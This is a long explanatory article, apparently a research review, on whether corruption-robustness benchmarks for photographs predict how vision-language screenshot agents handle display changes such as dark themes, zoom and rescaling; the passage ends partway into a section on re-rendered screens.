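# Whether image-corruption robustness research predicts the fragility of screenshot agents

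## What screenshot agents see and how image-corruption tests work

A screenshot agent is an AI system that operates software by receiving images of the screen and returning clicks and keystrokes. A user might ask it to change a setting or fill in a form, and it uses the same windows and menus a person would. Its central component is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models with tools for this.

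For about ten years, computer-vision researchers have tested object-recognition models by damaging photographs in fixed ways (blur, noise, fog, faded contrast) and counting the extra mistakes. Screens vary a lot because people switch on dark themes, enlarge text, zoom out and buy monitors with different resolutions. If the results on photographs predicted how well screenshot agents handle these changes, developers could use the many existing measurements and test fewer screens themselves.

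### One step, from screenshot to click

Suppose an agent has to turn off email notifications and has reached the settings page on a 1920×1080 screen. The model has no direct connection to the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a setup in which the developer's program captures a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with a structured request, such as a left click at the coordinate [512, 742]. The program performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. This cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text instead of requesting another action.

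The model's vision part divides the screenshot into a grid of small squares called patches, and its language part receives tokens, each of which represents one or more patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, a patch for the Claude models measures 28×28 pixels and becomes one token, so an image takes ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. The full screenshot of the settings page takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

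That may be more than a model accepts, in which case the image has to shrink first. Claude models from version 4.7 on take up to 4,784 tokens per image and can receive the settings page at full size. Other Claude models take up to 1,568. For them the page shrinks to 1456×819, the largest size of roughly the same shape that fits under the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. A blank strip along the bottom fills out the last row of patches, and the model receives 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. A 4K screen (3840×2160) exceeds even the larger limit and shrinks to 2576×1449. Anthropic's servers resize most oversized images automatically, but they reject oversized screenshots from the computer-use tool, so the developer's program has to resize those.

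OpenAI's *Images and vision* describes a similar scheme with 32-pixel patches. The settings page needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches. Some of OpenAI's smaller models allow at most 1,536 and would shrink the page, but GPT-5.5 allows 10,000 at its most detailed setting and would not. OpenAI recommends that setting for agents because the extra resolution improves click accuracy.

The language part of the model cannot go back to the pixels after they have been converted to tokens. If the "on" and "off" positions of a small switch produce nearly identical tokens, the model cannot recover the difference later in that step. Anthropic's tool can work around this with a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution, and Anthropic advises developers to keep it available for small text and tiny targets.

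Finally, the model writes a coordinate as text, digit by digit, and the program scales it back up to the real screen's size before clicking.

The name for the middle of this process, finding the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to, is grounding. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, give the usual way of scoring it. (GUI stands for graphical user interface.) Let *M* be the model, *s* a screenshot, *x* a description of the target element *y*, *B(y)* the rectangle that the element occupies, and *T* some change to the screenshot. The success rate over a test set *D* is then

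$$SR = \mathbb{E}_{(s,x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}[\,M(T(s),x)\in B(y)\,]\big]$$

or, in words, the share of test items on which the predicted point falls inside the target's box. When *T* does nothing, the formula gives clean accuracy, the performance on unchanged screenshots. A click one pixel outside the box scores the same zero as a click on the far side of the screen.

An agent in use can misclick for reasons that have little to do with image quality. Anthropic attributes near misses to very small targets or to detail lost when the screenshot is shrunk, and clicks on the wrong element to vague instructions or similar-looking elements nearby. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests grounding as a single step, with one screenshot, one instruction and no history, because in a longer task a failure might equally come from a misread instruction or a badly chosen action.

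Some agents get information from sources other than screenshots. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write code to operate the interface, and it offers a separate browser tool that returns the text of a page. Many systems can also supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on a screen. An agent with either kind of text can use it when the screenshot is illegible, so findings about corrupted images apply only to the part of an agent's performance that depends on the screenshot.

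### ImageNet-C

In this research, an image corruption is a fixed operation on an image's pixels, usually defined at several severities. In the mid-2010s, each research group tested networks on its own small selection of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) replaced these selections with a standard test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Their test, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a classifier has to identify the object from a list of 1,000 classes.

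| Family | Corruptions | Where they come from in photography |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a camera moving quickly, a camera rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on a lens or window, fog, daylight |
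| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting and the object's colour, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a low-resolution image, lossy file formats |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. The mildest damage is barely visible, and the worst leaves little of the image recognisable.

To turn 75 error rates into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich first add up a classifier's errors on one corruption across the five severities. Fog hides more than a change of brightness does, so raw sums for different corruptions are not comparable. They therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a classifier *f* and a corruption *c*, with *E* the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

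$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much stronger network, scored 76.7. Its corruption error was 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur, so it improved on AlexNet much more for brightness than for frosted-glass blur.

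A model can lower its mCE by being more accurate overall, which matters for any attempt at prediction. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the undamaged photographs and AlexNet 43.5%. So Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, so it compares how much corruption raises each model's error. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed while accuracy improved.

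They also discouraged training on the test corruptions, because networks fine-tuned on one type of blur in earlier experiments had not learned to handle other blurs. For development, they supplied four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of tiny changes, such as a picture growing slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18's answer changed between neighbouring frames of the scaling sequences 15.6% of the time. The paper's "flip rate" is this kind of probability divided by AlexNet's. Wang and colleagues use "flip rate" to mean the share of test items whose result changes, in either direction, when the screen changes. Their definition is simpler and is the one that suits screens.

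Researchers have since run corruption tests on vision-language models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of change to images, 42 of them at three severities, for 133 settings in all, and tests models with multiple-choice questions about the images. Scores are no longer relative to AlexNet's. The paper reports the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and also divides that loss by the difference between the model's accuracy with the image and without it. On MMBench, the more visual of the two question sets, removing the image lowered the accuracy of the nine main models by 44 to 51 points, from starting scores of 85 to 91. The models therefore answered about 40% of the questions correctly without seeing the image. A blind click on a screenshot would almost never be correct, which is one reason to be careful about applying these percentages to screenshot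 agents.

### How a screenshot differs from a photograph

Most of the fifteen corruptions imitate problems caused by cameras or weather, which don't affect screenshots. The computer copies a screenshot from its own memory, so poor focus and camera shake can't blur it, and dimming the monitor's backlight doesn't change it. For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues left lighting changes, perspective shifts and rotations out of their tests. A few corruptions do have counterparts in screenshots. Developers compress screenshots to speed up requests, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. Pixelation resembles the effect of enlarging a small image, and reduced contrast resembles the pale grey text on white that plenty of software uses.

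Screenshots also differ from photographs in content. In a typical ImageNet photograph, the object fills a fair part of the frame, and its outline, colour and texture all help identify it. A settings page is mostly flat areas of one colour with hard edges between them, plus rows of small text whose strokes may be only a pixel or two wide. Blurring by two pixels leaves a photographed dog easy to recognise but can close the gaps inside the letters of a menu label. The flat backgrounds probably help against other changes, though. Black letters on white stay distinct when the contrast falls by half, because there is no surrounding detail to obscure them.

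The targets an agent has to hit are small. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a target region covering 0.04% of the image, which they describe as smaller than most icons and text. On a 1920×1080 screen, that is a square about 29 pixels wide, or roughly one Claude patch, and an ordinary icon is not many times larger.

Screen elements can also look alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that confuses the formula bar of Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. A model has to use position and neighbouring labels to tell such elements apart, whereas a photo classifier never has to report a position.

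### Pixel-level and re-rendered changes

Take the settings page again, with its switch for email notifications and a blue "Save" button, and change it in two ways.

Blur is a pixel-level change, meaning that it alters a screenshot that already exists. A program replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The "Save" button, for example, stays in the same place, so the correct click is the same and a researcher can reuse the old answer key. Blurring destroys information, especially in small text.

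Switching the unblurred page to its dark theme is a re-rendered change, meaning that the software that draws the screen draws it again. The letters stay sharp but become light grey on near-black. The designers chose each new colour separately, so the blue button may turn a paler blue while a profile photo stays the same and an icon is replaced by a different drawing. Some elements may shift by a few pixels, but a person can still read everything that was there before. Browser zoom is also a re-rendered change, and it certainly moves elements, so the researcher has to find the target's new position before scoring anything.

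Inverting the colours of a finished screenshot does not accurately reproduce a dark theme, because it treats every pixel alike and turns a profile photo into a negative.

Zhao and colleagues are interested in variation between operating systems, themes, resolutions and renderers, most of which re-renders the screen. However, they test agents by applying Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, colour jitter, contrast adjustment and a lower pixel cap to finished screenshots. Their results are therefore direct evidence about blurred or shrunken images but only indirect evidence about themes. Wang and colleagues instead load saved web pages into a browser and edit each page's code to restyle it, scale it to 70% or reduce its font sizes. They then find the target's new bounding box and take the screenshot. They describe the aim as "semantically meaningful perturbations rather than pixel-level transforms".

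Pixel-level changes also occur in ordinary use. One example is shrinking a screenshot to fit the model's pixel budget, which happens whenever the screen is larger than the budget allows. A re-rendered change can add to the effect. If a user makes everything on the screen smaller, the text is already smaller before the screenshot is shrunk.

### Four meanings of "predict"

Someone with a full set of corruption results for photographs might want to predict how a dark theme or a smaller screen will affect an agent. "Predict" can mean four things here, and success at one guarantees little about the others.

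The most modest prediction is which changes hurt most. For example, if blur lowers accuracy more than faded contrast does on photographs, it would also do so on screenshots. A developer with time to test only three of twenty display settings could use a reliable ranking to choose them. The ranking has to be based on measured losses, because how severe a change looks can be misleading. Saxena and colleagues found that severe darkening lowered their models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1.

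The same corruptions can rank as most harmful for photographs and screenshots even when the accuracy drops differ in size. Blur could top both rankings, yet lower accuracy by five points on photographs and thirty on screenshots. Anyone deciding whether an agent is fit for use needs to know the drop on screenshots. An mCE of 76.7 can't be converted into missed clicks because it measures errors relative to AlexNet's. Averages can also hide instability. If a new theme turns ten of 100 clicks from hits into misses and nine from misses into hits, accuracy falls by one point, but the flip rate is 19%.

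A prediction can also be about which models are hurt least. ImageNet-C was built largely to measure this for classifiers, and the resulting ranking can differ from the one on clean images. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%), but its error rose less on corrupted ones (a relative mCE of 92.8 against 105.0). The matching claim for agents would be that the vision-language models that lose least on corrupted images also lose least when the screen changes. A test of this claim should compare losses rather than raw scores, because a generally stronger model will tend to score higher in both settings whether or not robustness carries over.

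The last meaning concerns whether training that helps on one kind of input also helps on the other. Adding stylised pictures to ResNet-50's training data, for example, cut its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, and the question is whether something similar would make an agent steadier under a dark theme. A ranking of models cannot settle this, because a third factor, such as model size, may affect both kinds of performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger versions of the same network design were more robust, and larger models may well be better at reading screens for unrelated reasons. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on corrupted images and compare its performance on re-rendered screens with that of an otherwise identical model without that training.

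## The case that corruption findings carry over to screenshots

Photo benchmarks and screenshot agents often involve the same models, which is the main reason to expect results from one to hold for the other. Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's family of openly downloadable models, supplies five of the eleven models in the first version of VLM-RobustBench. Its developers also trained it to operate graphical interfaces, using data from desktop, mobile and web software (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for operating computers, has the architecture of the older Qwen2.5-VL (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, *AgentHijack*, 2026), which researchers have also tested on corrupted images. Testing these models on blurred photographs therefore tests the part of an agent that processes screenshots, or something very close to it.

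### Lost detail and unfamiliar images

Corruption can harm a model in two ways, and the case for transfer differs between them.

It can destroy information. Let *Y* be what the model needs to know (say, where the notification switch is), *S* the screenshot, *T* a change to its pixels and *E* the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into tokens. Write *I(Y; X)* for how much *X* reveals about *Y*. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

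$$I(Y;\,E(T(S))) \;\le\; I(Y;\,T(S)) \;\le\; I(Y;\,S)$$

Neither the change nor the encoder can add information about the switch that the original screenshot lacked. If blur has turned two menu labels into the same grey smear, no later part of the model can separate them. This holds for any model, and for photographs as well as screenshots. It matters most for agents whose only view of the page is the screenshot. The agents in *MolmoWeb* (2026), for example, receive the instruction, their past actions and a screenshot, but not the page's code or accessibility tree.

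But the theorem only sets an upper limit, and doesn't show that a given blur removes the detail a given task requires. Many changes remove nothing. Inverting an image's colours, for example, loses no information, because inverting them again restores the original exactly. If a model does worse on the inverted image, the likely cause is that its encoder saw few such images in training. For changes of this kind, transfer depends on screenshots and photographs passing through the same encoder, with the same gaps in its training.

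Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence that the encoder matters this much. They attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors. Training the complete model on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary encoder, that training made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. They also concluded that the attacks mainly damage the visual features, before anything reaches the language part. However, an attacker searches for the worst possible change, while blur and fading are not chosen to cause errors, so these experiments are stronger evidence about where the model is weak than about which everyday changes will expose that weakness.

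### Who argues for transfer and who assumes it

Few people have argued that corruption findings carry over to screenshots. Saxena and colleagues come close when they write that robots built on vision-language models "inherently inherit the foundational weaknesses of their backbones", which is the shared-encoder argument applied to machines with cameras. In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model the whole route of an image from the user who captures it to the model that receives it, with 33 kinds of corruption along the way. A screenshot doesn't pass through a lens, but the developer's program still has to encode and send it.

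Zhao and colleagues assume transfer when they use blurred and recoloured screenshots to represent other themes and renderers. They justify this in one clause, saying that differences in theme and renderer introduce blurred boundaries and colour variations. That is plausible for some renderers but a large assumption for a dark theme.

Two other teams have compiled lists of disturbances for interfaces instead of photographs. Sun and colleagues take the phrase "common corruptions" from ImageNet-C, but apply it to nine disturbances such as pop-ups, accidental clicks, lost network connections and a changed screen resolution. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 42 kinds of interface noise by editing web pages and mobile apps, and groups them by whether they affect what the agent sees, when information arrives, how controls respond or what the content means. Both teams seem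 to have concluded that ImageNet-C's list misses most of what goes wrong on a screen, but neither offers evidence that the list is wrong about the problems it does cover.

### What VLM-RobustBench tested

Saxena and colleagues provide the most detailed ranking of corruptions for recent vision-language models. Their nine main models, which range from 4 to 30 billion parameters, are three sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2 and one Gemma 3. They also test two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering. A later version of the study, presented at ICML 2026, covers fifteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings.

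Each model answered 869 MMBench questions, which mostly test whether it can see what is in a picture, and 532 MMMU-Pro questions, which are exam-style problems in academic subjects with ten possible answers. Each answer had to be a single letter. The changes fall into ten groups.

| Group | Changes | Example of the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, motion, defocus, frosted glass, zoom | Gaussian blur with a radius of 2.5 pixels |
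| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper | 8% of pixels turned black or white |
| Weather | Fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter | Fog at full opacity |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG quality 20 |
| Geometric | Rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic distortion | Rotation by 30 degrees |
| Occlusion | Centre, random, grid | Centre block at a ratio of 0.5 |
| Colour and tone | Brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma (each up and down), hue shift, colour jitter | Contrast cut to a tenth |
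| Resolution | Downsampling, upsampling, sharpening, posterising, solarising | Image shrunk to 15% or enlarged sixfold |
| Overlays | Text, watermark, border | Lettering 72 pixels high |
| On or off | Greyscale, inversion, equalising, automatic contrast, channel swap, two mirror flips | No severities |

Solarising inverts only the pixels brighter than some threshold, so it belongs with the colour changes despite its place in the table.

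### Which changes did the most harm

Most changes had little effect. Accuracy on MMBench fell by more than ten points in only 58 of the 1,197 combinations of nine models and 133 settings. Spatial and resampling changes, which Saxena and colleagues define to include zoom blur and pixelation, account for 38 of the 58. The table shows the loss on MMBench at the highest severity, in percentage points, averaged within each family.

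| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Solarising | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Upsampling and elastic distortion, which pushes small regions of the picture in different directions, were the two most damaging changes for all nine models. On MMMU-Pro, those two and zoom blur were the three most damaging for every model, although their order varied. InternVL3.5-8B lost 12.3 percentage points of accuracy to zoom blur, 10.5 to elastic distortion and 9.6 to upsampling. It answered 41.0% of the questions correctly with clean images and 26.8% with no images, so zoom blur cancelled 12.3 of the 14.2 points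 that the images had added.

The published figures for losses from recolouring are patchy. The average loss of 1.6 points for severe darkening, mentioned earlier, is hard to reconcile with the 4.0 points that Saxena and colleagues report for the Qwen family. However, they also report that darkening turned a right answer into a wrong one on 2.5% to 6.6% of questions, depending on the model, so no model can have lost more than 6.6 points. They give no separate figure for contrast, but reduced contrast is never among a model's five most harmful changes, so it must have caused a smaller loss than the fifth. At the highest severity, that fifth-largest loss ranged from 5.7 points for the largest Qwen model to 12.7 for two of the InternVL models.

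Greyscale and swapped colour channels each lowered MMBench scores by 3.2 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Inversion lowered MMMU-Pro scores by only 1.4 points, and Saxena and colleagues take this difference to mean that perception depends on the usual colour relationships but reasoning does not. The MMBench result is surely more relevant to agents, since an agent has to see a button to click it.

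So colour changes can also do harm, sometimes more than spatial ones. Inversion was worse than shrinking an image to 15% of its size, which lowered scores by about 7.4 points on average across the nine models. The most damaging spatial changes were a sixfold enlargement and a warp that no display would produce. It is unclear why enlargement was so harmful, since it loses almost no information. Saxena and colleagues suggest that smoothing between pixels disturbs the patterns that encoders rely on inside each patch, but they do not report the size at which the enlarged images reached the models. Software may also have shrunk the images again to fit a pixel budget, or a model may have spread one object over hundreds of extra patches.

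The most common rescaling of a screenshot is much gentler. Shrinking a 1920×1080 screen to 1456×819 reduces it to 76% of its original width and height, nearly the same as the mildest downsampling in the test, which reduced images to 75%. No model lost more than 2.8 points on MMBench at that setting.

Averaged over all graded changes, the share of the picture's value that models lost on MMBench rose with severity, from 1.6% to 4.0% and then 9.7%. But in 30% of the pairings of a model with an image change, at least one increase in severity reduced the harm, and on MMMU-Pro the figure was 56%. Some of these reversals must be chance, since a difference of one question is enough to count. Frosted-glass blur is a real exception, with the InternVL models losing 9.8 points at the mildest setting, then 8.3 and 7.1 as severity increased. This kind of blur usually scrambles neighbouring pixels and then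 smooths the result, so a stronger setting may hide more of the scrambling.

Extra reasoning did not reduce the damage. Enlarging images sixfold lowered MMBench scores by 29.5 and 30.8 points for the two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering, and by 26.3 and 30.2 points for the ordinary versions of the same sizes. Reasoning before each click is therefore unlikely to protect a screenshot agent.

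### Where other benchmarks agree

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) introduced MLLM-IC in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. It has 40 kinds of corruption and sorts its questions by 34 abilities. They tested eleven models, most of them older than those in VLM-RobustBench. The supplement reports results on a subset of 50 questions per ability, where average accuracy on clean images was 65.0%. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points under blur, 8.8 under compression, 7.0 under noise, 5.7 under changes that distort shapes region by region, 1.8 under colour changes and 1.1 under geometric changes applied uniformly to the whole image.

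Blur did the most harm and colour changes were among the least harmful, which fits the view that losing detail hurts models most. Blur was the worst category for seven of the eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL result is useful here because the model is related to UI-TARS-1.5. It dropped from 78.7% to 65.3% under blur but only to 77.1% under colour changes. The difference between the effects of local warping and uniform geometric change also fits the elastic-distortion result.

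The results for compression conflict. JPEG at quality 20 lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families by less than one point each in VLM-RobustBench, yet compression ranked second for damage in MLLM-IC. MLLM-IC divides settings with a fixed range, such as JPEG quality, into five levels across that range, so its harshest compression may be much harsher than quality 20. Newer models may also have learned to tolerate compression from the web images in their training data. The 1.8-point average for colour changes does not contradict the inversion result, because an average over many changes can hide a large loss from one of them.

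The older *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) gives a third order, with shot noise and zoom blur as the strongest corruptions. Zoom blur is thus near the top in two studies with different models and questions, while the rank of noise varies between studies. Anyone using photo results to choose which display changes to test could rely on the findings that blur matters and that colour shifts short of inversion matter little, but the ranking in between is too unstable to use.

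### Answering a question is different from hitting a button

All of these benchmarks ask questions about a picture, whereas an agent must return a precise point. A model can be good at the first task and very bad at the second. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), a test of interface skills that is separate from the MMBench questions above, scored GPT-4o at 2.87 and Claude 3.7 at 4.66 for locating elements on a screen, although both planned tasks well. UGround-V1, a much smaller specialised model, scored 65.68. If a model's ability to discuss a picture is such a poor guide to its ability to point at things in it, a drop in the first ability might not predict a drop in the second.

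Those scores describe general models released in 2024 and early 2025, and their main gap was training in how to point. UGround's developers took Qwen2-VL, a general model, and trained it to locate elements. The developers of newer general models include that training from the start, as the Qwen3-VL report shows. Once a model can both recognise and locate elements, it uses the same tokens for both tasks, so a model that cannot tell from its tokens which of two icons is the bell will fail whether it has to name the bell or click on it. Zhao and colleagues scored predicted positions on degraded screenshots and found that low resolution reduced accuracy more than noise or recolouring did, which is at least the direction that the photo results suggest.

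The objection still holds in a narrower form. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly from a vague impression of the scene, or even by guessing blindly, but it can't click accurately that way. The same damage should therefore reduce accuracy more on screenshots than on photo questions, though nobody can work out how much more from the photo results. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that going from the mildest to the harshest blur cut one model's accuracy by 25% on questions about objects and their parts but by 17% on questions about spatial arrangement, and finding an icon requires both abilities.

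Rescaling also causes a problem that multiple-choice questions don't test. When an image shrinks, "a red bicycle" is still the correct answer, but the bicycle's coordinates change. A model that recognised every object and reported positions on the wrong scale would lose no points on a corruption benchmark, but it would miss every small target on a screen.

### What should happen if the findings transfer

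With these qualifications, the position yields four predictions about how a fixed set of agents or grounding models will perform when the screen changes.

1. Changes that remove fine detail, such as blur and heavy shrinking, cost more accuracy than changes of colour that keep light things light and dark things dark. Lower contrast, dimming and new accent colours should be cheap by comparison, and this should hold for nearly every model. The prediction fails if ordinary recolouring regularly costs as much as blur.

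2. Inversion is the exception among colour changes. On photographs it cost somewhat more than shrinking to 15%, so an inverted screenshot should produce one of the larger losses. A dark theme should do the same to the extent that it acts on the model as inversion does. If models handle inverted screenshots or dark themes with ease, then unfamiliar colours in photographs are a poor guide to unfamiliar colours on screens.

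3. Within one kind of change, more of it does more harm, on average. The photo results allow exceptions in something like three cases out of ten, so a single setting that hurts less than a milder one would not refute the prediction. A pattern with no overall slope would.

4. The models that lose least on corrupted photographs lose least when the screen changes. As with the photo classifiers, the most accurate model need not be the steadiest. In the 2024 benchmark, LLaVA-13B had the highest accuracy, but a much older model, ViLT, lost the smallest share of its own. VLM-RobustBench also gives an idea of how much agreement to demand. Ranking its nine main models by the average share of the picture's value that they lost, once on MMBench and once on MMMU-Pro, produces a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical orders. About two thirds of the disagreement comes from the largest Qwen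 model, the steadiest of the nine on MMBench and the third-worst on MMMU-Pro. Two sets of questions about pictures agree only this far, so a correlation of about 0.5 between photographs and screens would already count as a success for transfer, and a correlation near zero over a similar number of models would count against it.

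## The case that they do not carry over

Before screenshot agents existed, vision researchers argued about whether the classifiers that cope best with artificially damaged photographs also cope best with ordinary photographs from a new source, which is a version of the fourth prediction. If that link is weak, a link between photographs and software screens is harder to believe, because screens differ from photographs far more than two sets of photographs differ from each other.

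### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. Some settings were synthetic, made by altering existing images. These included 38 corruptions (including all of ImageNet-C's), stylised pictures and adversarial attacks. Others were natural, with unaltered images from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set that another team collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in varied scenes.

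Comparing raw scores would not have answered the question, because a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. Among the 78 models with standard training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model exceeds that prediction, and called the result effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

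Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier *f* on the clean test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images, and β(*x*) is the accuracy on the changed images expected of a standard model with clean accuracy *x*. β comes from a line fitted to the standard models' accuracies, expressed as log-odds instead of percentages.

In an invented example, three grounding models are tested on web pages at normal size and then on the same pages zoomed out. Many ordinary models have already been tested both ways, and their results lie on the line β(*x*) = 1.2*x* − 26, in percent.

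| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on zoomed pages | Loss | Expected accuracy on zoomed pages | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 9 | 82 | −1 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 10 | 46 | +4 |

Model A has the highest score on the zoomed pages and the smallest loss, but it does slightly worse than expected for a model of its quality. Model C is the weakest of the three and the only one that handles zoom better than expected. A is still the best agent to use. But researchers testing whether a trait measured on blurred photographs reappears on screens need the last column, because the other columns mix that trait with general skill.

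Taori and colleagues tested models trained for robustness or on extra data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness on corrupted images (r = 0.24) and did not correlate with robustness to adversarial attacks (r = −0.05). Several models were much more robust than expected on corruptions but not on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and it helped only a little. At best, it cut the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

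Results on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked results under the dataset changes more closely than the average over all corruptions did. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur did not become noticeably more robust on the new photographs, so the correlation is no reason to expect such training to help.

The weak correlation is good evidence that corruption scores do not measure a general ability to handle anything new. But because ImageNetV2 contains no deliberately damaged photographs, the correlation is poor evidence about whether artificial blur can stand in for real blur.

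### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had already found that the gains from robustness training can be very narrow. They trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs of 16 everyday categories. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a wide margin, but usually gained little or nothing on the others and sometimes got worse.

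The clearest case involves two kinds of noise that look very similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount. Networks trained on every available distortion except one of these two scored 11% to 14% on the one left out. Random guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

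Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed an explanation for when such training does help. They measured how similar two image changes are by comparing how each shifts a classifier's internal features. Training on altered images (augmentation) helped mostly with corruptions that resemble the alterations. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks rather like motion blur, and training on such pictures reduced errors on motion blur, whereas training on recoloured ones did not.

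They then built a new test from the ten corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C, choosing severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both tests about equally hard. All seven augmentation schemes they tried did worse on the new test. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had cut the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on the new test it cut the error only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Broader schemes kept more of their benefit, and the best combination cut the error to 48.3%, so some of what the networks learned was general.

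Robustness to one group of corruptions can even be nearly unrelated to robustness to another. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, and measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on each corruption. Losses on two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. If vision-language models behave the same way, a model's robustness to blur would be a poor guide to its robustness to recolouring, and there is even less reason to expect it to predict robustness to dark themes.

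The classifiers in these four older studies learned mostly from ImageNet's labelled photographs, whereas current vision-language models learn from huge collections of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this undermines ImageNet-C as a test. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's. They also created six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models, and the better ones had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new distortions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect the kinds of images a model has already seen.

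Something similar seems to apply to vision-language models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of their basic visual abilities, reports that they are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because corrupted images appear often in their training data. Corruption affected the models' final answers less than earlier stages of processing, which the study attributes to how little visual information reaches the answers at all. A benchmark that scores only answers could therefore overstate how well such a model sees.

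If a model's robustness depends largely on which corruptions it has seen before, photo benchmarks are a poor way to predict its robustness on screens. A model may have seen thousands of dark-themed screenshots but hardly any inverted photographs, or many blurry holiday pictures but no blurry settings pages. Its scores on photographs would not show how familiar it is with similar changes in screenshots.

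### When the software redraws the screen

When the theme or zoom changes, the interface re-renders, so the text stays sharp while the layout, icons and colours may all change together. Corruption tests apply one operation at a time and change nothing else.

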